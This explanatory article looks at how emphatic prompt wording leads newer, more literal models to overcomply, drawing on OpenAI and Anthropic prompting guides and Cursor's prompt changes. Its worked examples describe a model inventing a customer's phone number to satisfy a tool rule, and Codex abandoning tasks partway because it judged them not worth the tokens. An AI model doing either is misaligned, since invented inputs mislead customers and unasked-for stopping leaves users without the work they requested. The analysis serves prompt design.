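# Emphatic prompts and overcompliance when newer models follow instructions more closely

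## Why prompts are written with exaggerated force

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks, in response to written input called a prompt. Developers build products such as help desks and coding assistants on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and steer the models with instructions in ordinary language. They often exaggerate these instructions by putting them in capitals, writing "always" where they mean "usually", or labelling minor preferences as critical. The habit often began sensibly, after an earlier model ignored the same instruction stated plainly. It becomes a problem when a newer model follows the exaggerated wording more closely, because it can then do more than anyone wanted.

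### System prompts and tool calls

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user message. A developer can use it to give the model a role or a tone of voice, or to rule out certain questions, which are examples from The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. Users often never see it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's when the two conflict. The Model Spec uses "system message" for text that OpenAI inserts and "developer message" for the developer's text, but most people, including OpenAI in its guides, call the developer's text a "system prompt" as well.

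A tool is a program that the model can use for a particular job, such as searching the web or reading a file, and a tool call is the model's request to run it. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains the sequence with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool. The model replies with a tool call that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. The application runs the tool and sends the result back with everything that came before, and the model answers that it is 25 degrees. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. Every call to a tool in the developer's own application therefore adds at least one round trip.

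The model usually decides whether to call a tool. The developer can only influence that decision, and OpenAI recommends doing so by describing in the system prompt when to use each tool and when not to. Much of the most emphatic language in prompts concerns this decision.

### How an instruction gets louder

Prompt writing is mostly trial and error. The developer writes an instruction, runs the model on sample questions, looks at what went wrong and changes the wording. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* turns this into a routine in which the developer lists the instructions in a prompt, has a model criticise them, generates a revision, evaluates it and repeats. Developers can also fix some problems without rewording the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* points out that switching models is sometimes an easier way to cut cost or delay, and some models have a separate effort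 setting that controls how much they think and act on a request. But changing a sentence in a prompt takes a minute, so developers tend to try that first.

Suppose a newspaper runs an assistant that answers readers' questions and can search the web. Of every 100 messages, 40 concern things that may have changed since the model's training, such as who holds an office or what a ticket costs. Another 30 are about settled facts, like the year of a battle. The remaining 30 need no outside facts, such as requests to shorten a paragraph or messages of thanks. The newspaper therefore wants 40 searches. When the prompt doesn't mention searching, the model makes 10, which is its default.

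The developer adds the line "Search when the answer may have changed". The model now makes 20 searches, which is better but still half of what the newspaper needs. A reader asks who the finance minister is and gets the name of the previous one. Failing to use a tool or apply a rule when the situation calls for it is called undertriggering. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide to writing prompts for Claude models, uses both this term and its opposite. The developer reasonably concludes that the condition left too much to the model's judgement, since the model presumably did not identify the minister's name as an answer that may have changed.

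The developer therefore removes the condition, and the line becomes "Always search". Searches rise to 30. Then a reader who has just asked about the minister adds "and her deputy?", and the model again answers wrongly from memory, perhaps because it treated the follow-up as part of a question it had already looked up. After trying twice to fix the same fault, the developer is losing patience and writes "CRITICAL: You MUST search before EVERY answer". The model now makes 40 searches, the complaints nearly stop, and the line stays in the prompt.

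Each change answered a real failure, and it is hard to say at which step the developer should have acted differently. But nothing pushes the developer to tone the prompt down, because when a missed search leads to a wrong answer, somebody reports it, while hardly anyone reports a right answer that arrives a few seconds late because of an unneeded search.

The third version is still far from what the newspaper wants. A model that followed it literally would search before replying to "thank you", before shortening a paragraph the reader had pasted in, and before repeating something it had just said. For the newspaper, that would mean 100 searches, 60 of them unnecessary. Anthropic lists translation, summaries and general-knowledge questions among the tasks that need no tool, and adds that for light tasks the overhead of a tool call can exceed the work itself.

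The prompt works anyway, because the model obeys only part of it. The share of the distance between its default and the request that a model moves when instructed is its uptake:

uptake = (searches made − default) / (searches requested − default)

For the third version this gives (40 − 10) / (100 − 10), or one third. The developer asked for 90 more searches than the default and got 30 more, which is the number the newspaper needed. Over-instruction means asking for more than one wants because one expects less than full compliance. A few rounds of fixing failures will produce it even if the developer never planned it.

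Even when the model makes the right number of searches, some may be for the wrong questions. Of the 40, perhaps 34 are for questions that needed a search and 6 are for questions that did not. Those 6 are cases of overtriggering, which is using a tool or applying a rule when the situation doesn't require it. Overtriggering is one form of overcompliance, which is following an instruction further than its author wanted. A model can also overcomply without calling any tool too often. For example, if the newspaper's prompt said "give full details of opening hours", the model might list every public holiday for the next two years.

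### Force, scope and repetition

Rewriting "Search when the answer may have changed" as "CRITICAL: You MUST search before EVERY answer" makes the instruction more forceful and also extends it to every answer. Developers rarely separate these two changes.

Emphasis raises the force of an instruction without changing its content, as "CRITICAL", "MUST" and capital letters do. Scope words, such as "every", "always", "never" and "if in doubt", determine how many cases an instruction covers. "EVERY" in the newspaper's prompt is both, since the word sets the scope and the capitals add force.

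Removing the emphasis from an instruction doesn't change how many messages it covers. "Search before every answer" has no emphatic wording and applies to all 100 messages, while "CRITICAL: You MUST search when the answer may have changed" applies to only 40. A developer who worries about excess and only softens the tone of the third version will leave its scope unchanged.

Repetition often accompanies both. After the second failure, many developers would also paste the rule at the end of the system prompt and into the description of the search tool. This is a kind of emphasis because it leaves the rule's content unchanged, but unlike capitals, it can lead to inconsistent instructions. If someone later narrows the rule in one place and forgets the other two, the model has one narrow instruction and two broad ones about the same thing.

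Each new version of the prompt is both more forceful and broader in scope, so the developer cannot tell which change increased the searches. "Search when the answer may have changed" covers 40 messages. "Always search", on an ordinary reading, covers the 70 that ask for a fact of some kind, and "before EVERY answer" covers 100. An uptake of one third throughout gives 20, 30 and 40 searches, which are the figures in the story. In this invented case, the wider scope accounts for the whole improvement, but the developer would still conclude that the capitals helped. Experiments are needed to find out how emphasis affects real models.

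### Emphatic prompting before 2025

What follows is history, and it concerns models that developers have long since replaced.

Professionals also wrote emphatic prompts. In 2023, a bug in the ChatGPT iPhone app exposed text passed between ChatGPT and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The Decoder reported that the text was probably a system-level instruction on what to tell the user when DALL-E 3 lacked the capacity to make every picture requested. It contained both capital letters and the word "please".

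Meanwhile, some users offered the model a tip for a good answer. Others threatened it, and a few told it in capitals that it would die if it broke a constraint. Similar advice soon reached the research literature. *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, December 2023) lists 26 principles for writing prompts. It recommends adding "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!", using the phrases "You MUST" and "You will be penalized", and repeating a specific word or phrase several times within a prompt. It also recommends leaving out "please" to get more concise answers.

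Bsharat and colleagues tried each principle on 20 questions, with and without the recommended wording, and had people compare the answers. For GPT-4 they reported average improvements of 57.7 per cent in quality and 36.4 per cent in accuracy. Those averages combine the tips and penalties with plainer advice, such as giving examples or naming the intended audience, so they don't isolate the effect of forceful wording. They also caution that models with other architectures might respond differently.

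Readers had doubts at the time too. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user named Martin asked whether "You will be penalized" made any sense, since nobody penalises the model. Someone replied that there was indeed no penalty, but that the phrase was an effective way to instruct the model. They added that responses to such expressions may change over time, a caution that has held up better than most of the advice.

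### What closer instruction following changes

Model makers have since trained their models to do what the prompt says. In its guidance for the Claude 4 models, as of August 2025, Anthropic described them as trained to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations, and said that customers who had liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models might now have to ask for it. A model that follows instructions closely therefore discounts an exaggerated request less and also adds less to a modest one.

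This is usually called literal instruction following, which means acting on the exact wording without inferring unstated exceptions or extensions. For example, Anthropic says that if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even where the user may have wanted them made. OpenAI similarly says that GPT-4.1 can take unclear instructions literally and produce unexpected results.

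OpenAI says it wants its assistant to respect both the explicit wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. The wording of the newspaper's prompt covers 100 messages, but the intent covers only 40. The emphasis makes that intent harder to recover, because a developer who writes "CRITICAL", "MUST" and "EVERY" appears to have considered exceptions and ruled them out. A model that skips the search before saying "you're welcome" is then disobeying an order that the developer marked as critical.

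Anthropic compares the bare rule "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. The explanation gives the model some basis for judging similar cases, such as other unpronounceable symbols. Capitals convey only that the rule matters a great deal, not where it stops applying.

To see the effect of changing models, suppose the newspaper switches to one with the same default of 10 searches but an uptake of nine tenths.

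| Wording | Messages it covers | Searches at an uptake of 1/3 | Searches at an uptake of 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Search when the answer may have changed" | 40 | 20 | 37 |
| "Always search" | 70 | 30 | 64 |
| "CRITICAL: You MUST search before EVERY answer" | 100 | 40 | 91 |

If the prompt is left unchanged, searches rise from 40 to 91, and at least 51 of those are unnecessary. The developer may well conclude that the new model is wasteful, although it is more or less following the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned customers about versions of this problem since 2025. Revising a prompt written for one model so that it works on another is called prompt migration. Here, the developer would restore the first sentence they, abandoned, which now produces 37 searches. That figure assumes the default is still 10 searches. A new model can have different defaults as well as a higher uptake,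 in which case the original sentence may also produce too many or too few searches.

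## GPT-4.1 and the order to always call a tool

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 for developers in April 2025 and told them to expect to revise some of their existing prompts. According to the *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred more of what the writer intended. Older prompts could therefore fail because of what they omitted as well as what they exaggerated. If the newspaper's prompt told the assistant to answer in one paragraph, an older model might have made an exception for a reader who wanted a list of polling stations. With GPT-4.1, the developer might have to write that exception into the prompt. OpenAI expected that one firm, unequivocal sentence would "almost always" be enough to correct the model's behavior.

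OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives test scores to support the claim that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely than GPT-4o, but its only support for "more literally" is a remark that early testers had noticed it. GPT-4.1 scored 49.1 per cent on the hard part of an internal instruction-following test, against 29.2 per cent for GPT-4o. On IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, it scored 87.4 against 81.0. The earlier GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on both tests. These scores rise when a model carries out more of its instructions, but they give little evidence of whether it takes any of them too far. Closer instruction following can also reduce excess. In OpenAI's internal tests, unneeded edits to code fell from 9 per cent with GPT-4o to 2 per cent with GPT-4.1.

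### Capitals, bribes and tips

OpenAI advises developers that capitals and "other incentives like bribes or tips" are generally unnecessary. It recommends starting without them and adding them only if a particular prompt needs them. It also warns that if an existing prompt contains them, this "could cause GPT-4.1 to pay attention to it too strictly". The warning applies to lines like the newspaper's "CRITICAL: You MUST search before EVERY answer", but it is hedged, and OpenAI offers no test or example to support it.

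The advice comes last in a sequence for debugging prompts. OpenAI suggests that developers first look for conflicting, underspecified or wrong instructions, and then add examples of what they want. When instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one closer to the end of the prompt. OpenAI recommends placing instructions both before and after any long documents in a prompt. If the two copies differ, the model will probably follow the second.

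### A missing phone number

OpenAI's main example of a rule that backfires is "you must call a tool before responding to the user", which is written without capitals. OpenAI warns that models may invent the tool's inputs, or send empty values, when they don't have enough information to call it properly. The guide doesn't show this happening, but its sample prompt for NewTelco, a fictional phone company, can illustrate it. NewTelco's assistant has one tool that looks up company policies by topic and another that fetches a customer's account. The account tool requires a phone number in the form (xxx) xxx-xxxx. One of OpenAI's suggested test messages, "Why was my last bill so high?", doesn't include one.

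Suppose NewTelco's prompt contained the bare rule. To explain the bill, the model has to look up the customer's account, and the account tool requires a number that the customer hasn't given. A human agent would ask for it. But asking counts as a response, and the rule requires a tool call before any response. To follow the rule, the model could look up the company's billing policy, which requires only a topic, but this wouldn't explain the bill. Or it could call the account tool with a blank or an invented number, using the required format as a guide to what a plausible number looks like. The tool would presumably return an error if nobody has that number, but if it belongs to another customer, the model may explain that customer's bill instead.

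This is overcompliance, and it defeats the rule's purpose. The developer presumably wanted to stop the model from guessing about customers' accounts, but the model now guesses the input to the tool instead of the answer. The mistake is harder to notice because the reply contains figures from a real account.

OpenAI's fix is to add a condition that the model should ask the user if it lacks the information it needs to call the tool. The bare rule ruled out asking, which is the only sensible response in that situation. The actual NewTelco prompt includes this condition and also narrows the rule, requiring a tool call only before "answering factual questions" about the company, its products or a user's account. Asking for a phone number doesn't answer a factual question, so the narrower wording alone might have been enough. It also means the model doesn't have to look anything up when a customer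 only says thank you.

Removing emphasis would not have the same effect, since a rule in lower case still covers every response. Softer wording might make the model break the rule more often, but it wouldn't specify when it should. Suppose that 100 customers ask about their bills and 80 of them have given their number. Suppose also that the model always follows the emphatic rule but follows the softened one four times in five, whether or not it has the number.

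| Instruction | Lookups with the right number | Lookups with an invented number | Replies without a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic rule | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Softened rule | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| Rule with the added condition | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The last two rows each have 20 replies without a lookup. With the added condition, all 20 ask for a missing number, but with the softened rule, 16 go to customers who had already given theirs, and the model answers them without checking. A model with good judgement would do better under the softened rule than this example shows, because it would mostly skip the calls it couldn't make properly. But a developer who counts on that is relying on the model to infer the intent behind the rule, which OpenAI says GPT-4.1 does less than its predecessors.

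Softening can still help when a model is too strict everywhere. LivePerson, a company that sells customer-service software, documented prompt changes for moving to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. The original prompt included an instruction to offer only information found in the supplied text, with the threat that otherwise "you will be penalized, and I will be very upset!" One revision deletes the threat. Another also adds permission to include anything in the text that seems relevant.

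A developer can also make tool calls compulsory through an API setting. OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service* demonstrates this setting, which forces the model to call a tool every time, with the older GPT-4 Turbo. Softening the prompt or adding the condition to it wouldn't help here, because the model can't reply with a plain question. The developer would have to turn the setting off or make "ask the customer" a tool.

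OpenAI says the failures described in its guide are not unique to GPT-4.1, and it gives no figures for how often any model invents tool inputs. The guide doesn't show that the problem became more common as models began to follow instructions more closely, though one would expect it to.

### Sample phrases and "irrelevant information"

In the second failure case in OpenAI's guide, a developer includes sample phrases in a prompt to indicate tone, but the model can repeat them verbatim and start to sound repetitive. This case involves no emphasis or scope word. OpenAI recommends telling the model to vary the phrases.

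The NewTelco prompt forbids the model to repeat a sample phrase within a conversation but allows it to vary the phrases. The model needs that permission because the prompt requires a message after every tool call and supplies only two phrases for it. Without the option to vary them, the model would have no permitted phrase left by the third lookup. In the reply that OpenAI prints, GPT-4.1 writes "Let me check the latest details for you", which combines two of the three phrases supplied for use before a lookup.

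OpenAI set no limit on another rule in the same prompt, which says the assistant must "always" greet the user with a sentence that ends "how can I help you?" In the printed reply, the assistant says this to a customer who has just asked what international service will cost on a trip to France. OpenAI intended that reply, so it isn't overcompliance, though a real phone company might not want it. In the worked example that accompanies the prompt, the assistant's second message has no greeting. Only the example shows this limit, although OpenAI advises developers to state in their rules any important behaviour that their examples demonstrate.

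The tool rule was too broad, whereas OpenAI's Prompt Migration Guide discusses an instruction that is too vague: "Do not include irrelevant information." The guide warns that GPT-4.1 may struggle to decide what counts as irrelevant, so it could leave out essential details through excessive caution or include too much. Because the error can go in either direction, making the instruction more or less emphatic wouldn't reliably fix it. The guide's improved version asks for facts directly related to a named topic and excludes personal anecdotes, unrelated historical context and side discussions. This gives the model clearer guidance, but it could apply the new exclusions too literally. If a reader of the newspaper asked what witnesses had seen at a fire, the ban on personal anecdotes could exclude the answer.

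OpenAI also tested a migrated prompt. It took a published prompt that asks a model to judge which of two assistants gave the better answer. It then measured how often the model agreed with human judges on 200 rows of conversation data, scoring each conversation's two turns separately.

| Judge | Agreement on turn 1 | Agreement on turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 77% | 72% |
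| GPT-4.1, migrated prompt | 80% | 72% |
| Other humans | 81% | 76% |

The old prompt worked slightly better on the new model than it had before. Revising it added three points on the first turn and nothing on the second. With 200 rows, three points are at most six judgements, so chance could account for much of the gain. The original prompt was polite and had no words in capitals, and the revision that OpenAI prints defines the criteria for a good answer and explains when to declare a tie. The test therefore concerns clarity and doesn't show the effect of emphasis.

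The Prompt Migration Guide includes an optional step for developers who would rather not edit by hand, in which a model revises the prompt according to a list of ten best practices. The instructions for this step include the rules about asking the user for missing information and varying sample phrases. They don't mention capitals, bribes or tips, and they require the model to keep the original text unless it directly contradicts a best practice. A developer who entered the newspaper's third prompt could easily get it back with "CRITICAL", "MUST" and "EVERY" intact.

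### The reminders that OpenAI wrote in capitals

OpenAI's guide advises against capitals but uses them in the reminders it recommends for the prompts of agents, models that work through a task in many steps. The first reminder tells the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. The second tells it to read the relevant files when it isn't sure what they contain, and ends "do NOT guess or make up an answer". The third, which is optional, begins "You MUST plan extensively before each function call" and later uses "DO NOT" to tell the model not to rely on function calls alone.

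OpenAI reports that these reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". In this test, the model receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and must write a fix. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. If the score with the reminders was the 55 per cent given elsewhere in the guide, the score without them was about 35 per cent in the first case and about 46 per cent in the second.

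It doesn't show that capitals work, though, because the reminders added content as well as emphasis. A prompt without them may never have told the model to persist or to plan. OpenAI's limited breakdown of the results gives little support to the capitals. The planning reminder has the most capitals, and OpenAI credits explicit planning with an increase of only 4 per cent. The persistence reminder has none. OpenAI reports no run with the same reminders in lower case, which would be needed to measure what the capitals contributed. It has since printed the planning reminder both ways, with capitals in the GPT-5.1 guide, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, and without them in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, which has "You must plan extensively".

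Asking for too much also carries little penalty on SWE-bench Verified, because a fix that passes the tests gets the same score however many files the model read. The model also has no user to consult. In the full prompt behind its best score, OpenAI tells the model that it has everything it needs in one folder and should solve the problem before coming back. In the printed example, the whole bug report is "Typerror...", and GPT-4.1 replies that this is too vague to start debugging. It then lists the folder's contents to look for clues, which is reasonable because the folder may well contain them.

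The model can get the missing phone number only from NewTelco's customer, not from its tools, so it must end its turn to hear the answer. Under the persistence reminder, however, the model should end its turn only when it is sure that the problem is solved. Taken literally, the reminder has the same gap as the tool rule. OpenAI recommends the reminder for all agent prompts but leaves it out of its own prompt for NewTelco. It also notes that developers can adapt the wording, which it had optimised for coding.

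### What OpenAI has kept

GPT-4.1 is now an old model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the change in January (OpenAI, 2026). Developers could keep using it through the API, but OpenAI plans to shut it down there on 14 January 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement.

OpenAI still gives this advice late in the model's useful life. Its current documentation page, *Using GPT-4.1*, repeats the passages on capitals and failure cases word for word, along with the capitalised reminders. The page adds a short migration checklist: developers should review their prompts for literal instruction following, add explicit rules on persistence and tool use where needed, and test the result. OpenAI's general advice on prompts also recommends pinning a product to a dated version of a model to keep its behaviour consistent, with a GPT-4.1 version as the example,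 but this postpones migration only until the shutdown date.

OpenAI's newer guide *Using GPT-6.2* still tells the model to persist, though no longer in capitals, and to stop and ask the user only in a few situations, such as when it is "concretely blocked". A missing phone number would presumably still be a reason to ask.

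## GPT-5 in Cursor and the order to gather the full picture

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a project, read its files and edit them. The agent runs on models from several companies, and Cursor adjusts its system prompt for each one. OpenAI let Cursor test GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives the fullest account of how Cursor then changed its prompt.

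One block of the old prompt was labelled "maximize_context_understanding". Context here means the project information available to the model while it works. The block began "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and continued "Make sure you have the FULL picture before replying". It also told the model to use more tool calls or clarifying questions "as needed". OpenAI reports that this worked well with older models, which needed encouragement to analyse context thoroughly. Cursor also says that when it first built its agent, in late 2024, models were much worse at choosing their own context.

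With GPT-5, the block was counterproductive. On smaller tasks, the model often kept searching when it already knew enough to answer. OpenAI explains that GPT-5 was naturally "proactive at gathering context" and didn't need to be told to do so. Cursor removed "maximize_" from the label and softened the language about thoroughness. Its team then saw the model make better decisions about when to search and when to rely on what it knew.

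OpenAI doesn't report how many searches GPT-5 made before or after the change. *GPT-5 is now available in Cursor* (Sanger, 2025) collects first impressions from five Cursor engineers, none of whom mentions the block. The evidence is therefore OpenAI's short report of what Cursor's team observed, in a guide meant to help developers adopt the model.

### What Cursor changed in the wording

OpenAI prints only part of each version. The printed parts compare as follows.

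| Old wording | New wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "maximize_context_understanding" | "context_understanding" | The label no longer makes a maximum the goal |
| "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" | No counterpart | A general demand and its emphasis are gone |
| "Make sure you have the FULL picture before replying" | Gather more if an edit "may partially fulfill" the request and the model is "not confident" | The scope shrinks from every reply to doubtful edits, and the model can stop once it is confident |
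| "Use additional tool calls or clarifying questions as needed" | "Bias towards not asking the user for help" if the model can find the answer itself | A free choice becomes a preference for tools |

Like "EVERY" in the newspaper's prompt, "FULL" combines scope and emphasis.

The new lines aren't especially soft, although OpenAI describes the change as softening. They still instruct the model to gather more information and use more tools, but now specify when. The last line even favours tools more than the old one did, because it discourages asking the user instead. Cursor still got fewer unnecessary searches, which suggests that the narrower scope mattered more than the tone. But Cursor changed everything at once, and the lines that OpenAI left out may have mattered too.

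### A picture that is never full

The old block did contain a stopping condition, since the model could reply once it had the full picture, but a model can hardly ever tell when it has the full picture of a software project. Suppose a user asks Cursor to change the label on a button from "Send" to "Submit". The model finds the file with the button, which uses a shared component that also appears on six other pages. A test checks the old label, and a separate file holds the translations. Everything the model reads mentions something it hasn't read yet. Some of this matters, such as the test, which will fail after the change, but the block gave the model no way to tell that the test mattered more than the six other pages.

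Suppose a task needs three file reads. An older model that tends to stop searching early makes one by default and three with the block. GPT-5 makes three by default, so if the block still adds two, it makes five, and two are unnecessary.

In the newspaper example, the excess came from a higher uptake, while the default stayed at 10 searches. Here, a change in the default is enough to explain the excess, even if GPT-5 responds to the wording no more strongly than the older model did. One can't calculate the uptake, because "the FULL picture" doesn't specify a number of reads. OpenAI blames the default, but it also says that GPT-5 follows instructions "with surgical precision", so the default and a higher uptake may both have played a part.

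The right fix depends on why the model gathers too much context. If it now gathers enough without being told to, the developer can delete the instruction. If it still gathers too little by default and only follows the instruction more closely, deleting the instruction brings back the original problem, and the developer needs a plainer version instead. Cursor kept a narrower prompt block, presumably because it still wanted extra checking when an edit might be incomplete.

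### Telling the model when to stop

OpenAI offers several ways to limit searching. The simplest is to lower the effort setting. The default is medium, and OpenAI says many workflows get consistent results at medium or even low. But the setting applies to the whole request, so lowering it may also reduce how much the model thinks about a difficult edit.

A developer can also write a stopping point into the prompt. OpenAI's sample lists two signs that the model has searched enough: it can name the exact content to change, and roughly 70 per cent of the top results point to the same area. If the results conflict, the model may run one more batch of searches. After that it should act, and search again only if a check fails or something new comes up. In the "Send" button example, the model could stop after finding the right file. It would miss the test at first, but would search again when the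 test failed.

The strictest version is a fixed budget, "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls". OpenAI pairs this with permission to answer "even if it might not be fully correct", which it calls an escape hatch. Without that permission, a model told to be sure of its answer but limited to two tool calls could not always obey both instructions. If the model needs more time, it should tell the user what it has found and what is still open, and continue if the user agrees.

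The right limit also depends on how serious a mistake would be. OpenAI wants a shopping assistant to check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before taking a payment than before running a search.

Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI asks for thoroughness instead of restraint. Its prompt for the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, where extra reading carries no penalty, tells GPT-5 to be "100% certain" of its solution and sets no limit on tool calls. At the minimal effort setting, OpenAI considers reminders to persist "particularly critical", and planning instructions matter more because the model does less planning of its own. The same model can therefore need more or less forceful prompts depending on the effort setting.

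Other companies had this problem too. In a guide on OpenAI's website, Hillary Bush lists tool overuse among the issues that recurred at hundreds of startups, along with the opposite problem, underthinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* covers correct answers that take too long on trivial requests. It attributes the delay to an effort setting that is too high, a prompt with no clear definition of done, or conflicting guidance.

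### Where Cursor pushed harder

Cursor also made parts of its prompt more insistent. GPT-5 sometimes interrupted longer tasks to ask the user before acting, so Cursor told it to "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan, and explained that users would see its edits as proposals they could reject. This explanation gives the model a reason to act without asking, but the reason doesn't apply to actions like deleting a database.

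Cursor (2025) later described its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of OpenAI's model specialised for coding. Cursor's editor has a tool that reports likely errors in code, and Codex tended not to use it when given only the tool's description. Cursor got much better results by telling Codex to call the tool "after substantive edits". This scope condition corrected the undertriggering without any emphasis.

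Another instruction made Codex do too little. Cursor had told it not to be wasteful and to preserve tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. Codex became less likely to take on ambitious tasks, and it sometimes stopped partway with a message that it wasn't supposed to waste tokens and didn't think the task was worth continuing. This is also overcompliance. Like the old order to get the full picture, the instruction set a goal without a limit, and it didn't indicate how many tokens a large task was worth.

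### A scheduling prompt that contradicts itself

An instruction can also go too far by conflicting with another one. OpenAI illustrates this with a prompt for CareFlow Assistant, a fictional assistant that books medical appointments based on patients' symptoms.

Suppose a man tells CareFlow that he has severe chest pain. CareFlow must "always" look up a patient's profile before taking any other action, but it must also respond to urgent symptoms by telling the patient to call 911 "immediately before any scheduling step". Reading the profile, then mentioning 911, then scheduling might satisfy both instructions, but the man would have to wait for a database lookup, which is hard to reconcile with "immediately".

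The rules on consent conflict more directly. CareFlow must never schedule an appointment unless the patient's chart records explicit consent, but in urgent cases it must assign the earliest slot that day "without contacting" the patient. It may also tentatively hold a slot if it doesn't know whether the patient has consented. The model might conclude that holding a slot doesn't break the consent rule because a held slot isn't yet an appointment.

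GPT-5 can work through such questions before it answers, by generating text known as reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI, it uses these tokens to look for a way to reconcile the rules "rather than picking one instruction at random". Picking one rule would break the other but would be quicker, because reconciling them requires the model to find a reading on which they are compatible and check it against the rest of the prompt. If the rules truly conflict, no such reading exists, and the model can take a long time to establish that. OpenAI therefore warns that contradictory prompts can damage GPT-5's performance more than that of other models.

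Much of the difficulty comes from absolute words like "always", which turn any exception stated elsewhere into a contradiction. If the prompt said that CareFlow *normally* looks up the profile first, an emergency would be an ordinary exception. A developer who has written several such rules at different times, each after a different complaint, may not notice that they overlap.

OpenAI fixed the first conflict by telling the model to skip the lookup in an emergency and go straight to the advice about 911. For the second, it changed the rule so that CareFlow assigns the slot "after informing" the patient. OpenAI says this is consistent with scheduling only with consent, but telling someone about an appointment isn't the same as getting their agreement, so the model still has to reconcile the two rules. OpenAI says its fixes made GPT-5's reasoning much more efficient but gives no measurements.

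### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI was already recommending shorter prompts in 2025. *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* states that shorter, clearer instructions can perform better. OpenAI (2025) made "less is more" the core principle for prompting GPT-5-Codex and warned that too much prompting can reduce quality. OpenAI's guides for later models have been less consistent.

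| Model | Absolute words | Length of the prompt | Existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No warning; samples use "MUST" | Keep it roughly the same when fixing faults | Make small edits |
| GPT-5.2 | No warning; a sample uses "MUST" | No general advice | Leave them unchanged at first |
| GPT-5.5 | Keep them for rules without exceptions | Shorter | Start afresh |
| GPT-5.6 | No warning | Shorter | Start from one that works and remove parts |
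| GPT-6 | No warning | No advice to shorten | Check instruction files for conflicts |

GPT-5.1 could be too brief and could end long tasks early, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) suggests emphasising persistence and completeness. One sample prompt tells the model to be "extremely biased for action". A sample for restaurant bookings tells the model that it "MUST" call the reservation tool when a user asks for a table, and then to ask for any missing detail, the same condition OpenAI had recommended for GPT-4.1.

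OpenAI also tested a prompt for GreenGather, a fictional event-planning agent. The prompt told the model to avoid tools for simple questions but to "always" search for events with more than 30 guests. The model made unnecessary tool calls even when someone asked about a dinner for 20. The "always" rule doesn't cover that dinner, so either the model applied the rule too broadly or another line caused the calls, such as the one telling it to prefer tools whenever the answer names a venue. To fix such faults, OpenAI has GPT-5.1 find the lines behind each one and then make small edits, with the instruction "Do not redesign the agent from scratch".

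OpenAI's next guide, the *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, was even more conservative. It says that most existing prompts "migrate cleanly" and advises developers to switch models without changing the prompt, so that they can see the new model's effect. This is good experimental practice. The guide also notes that GPT-5.2 takes more tool actions than GPT-5.1 in interactive use, yet its sample prompt for a research assistant says that if the model is "on the fence" about whether browsing would help, "you MUST browse". The rule covers general questions such as "what is an AI agent?" and exempts only creative requests and users who ask the model not to browse. It is close to the newspaper's third prompt, although a research assistant has better reason to search.

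OpenAI reversed this advice with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for true invariants, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgement, including when to search, it recommends decision rules. One sample instructs the model to check after each result whether it can answer the main request with useful evidence, and to answer if so. Another allows a further search "only when" one of five conditions holds, such as a missing date. This sample uses "only" for a matter of judgement, which the guide cautions against, but the conditions specify when the rule applies.

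Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted OpenAI's advice to begin with a "fresh baseline" and the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires. OpenAI warned only against carrying over every instruction, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* put it more bluntly as "don't reuse your old prompts". OpenAI explained that older prompts often spell out the process in detail because earlier models needed help staying on track, and that this detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical.

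OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* still recommends short prompts but no longer recommends starting from scratch. It advises developers to take a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeat the same tests. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent while using 41 to 66 per cent fewer tokens. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. They don't isolate the effect of reducing emphasis, because OpenAI's advice for making prompts leaner includes cutting examples and simplifying tool descriptions as well as removing repetition.

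OpenAI warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions, and recommends stating each rule once. It therefore attributes the unnecessary requests to emphasis rather than to the scope of the instruction, though it gives no figures for the effect. It also says that GPT-5.6 is better at inferring what the user is trying to achieve, which should make exaggerated wording less of a problem but evidently doesn't eliminate it.

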